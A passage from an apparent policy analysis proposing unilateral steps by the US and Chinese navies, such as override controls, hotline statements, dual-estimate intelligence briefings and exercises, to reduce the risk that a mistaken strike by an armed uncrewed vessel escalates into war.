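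Each navy could keep its armed uncrewed vessels away from the other's crewed warships, which would reduce the chance of killing sailors by mistake. Each could also install recorders and override controls for its own purposes. After a vessel fired, the recorders would help its admiral find out what it did, which he would need to know before explaining the incident to anyone else.

Beijing could give a duty officer standing permission to answer the hotline and say that an investigation had begun, without apologising, assigning blame or waiting for the leadership's full position. This statement would not commit China to anything, but it would reduce some of the silence that frustrated American officials in 2001 and 2023. Washington could give its own duty officers the same permission.

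Training could reduce mirror-imaging without the rival's cooperation. Intelligence officers could be trained to brief the president after a shot with two estimates of the chance that someone ordered it, one assuming the rival has strict rules and one assuming it has permissive rules, and to say how confident analysts are in each. If several vessels had fired, the officer should add that they might share a software fault. A president who saw both estimates from the worked example, 0.99 and 0.67, would at least know that the decision depended on which rules the rival followed, and that nobody had established this.

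Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Either military could write and practise such scenarios without the other's permission, with some officers playing the country that had the accident and others the country that was hit. The first group would learn how long its own headquarters takes to find out whether anyone ordered the strike.
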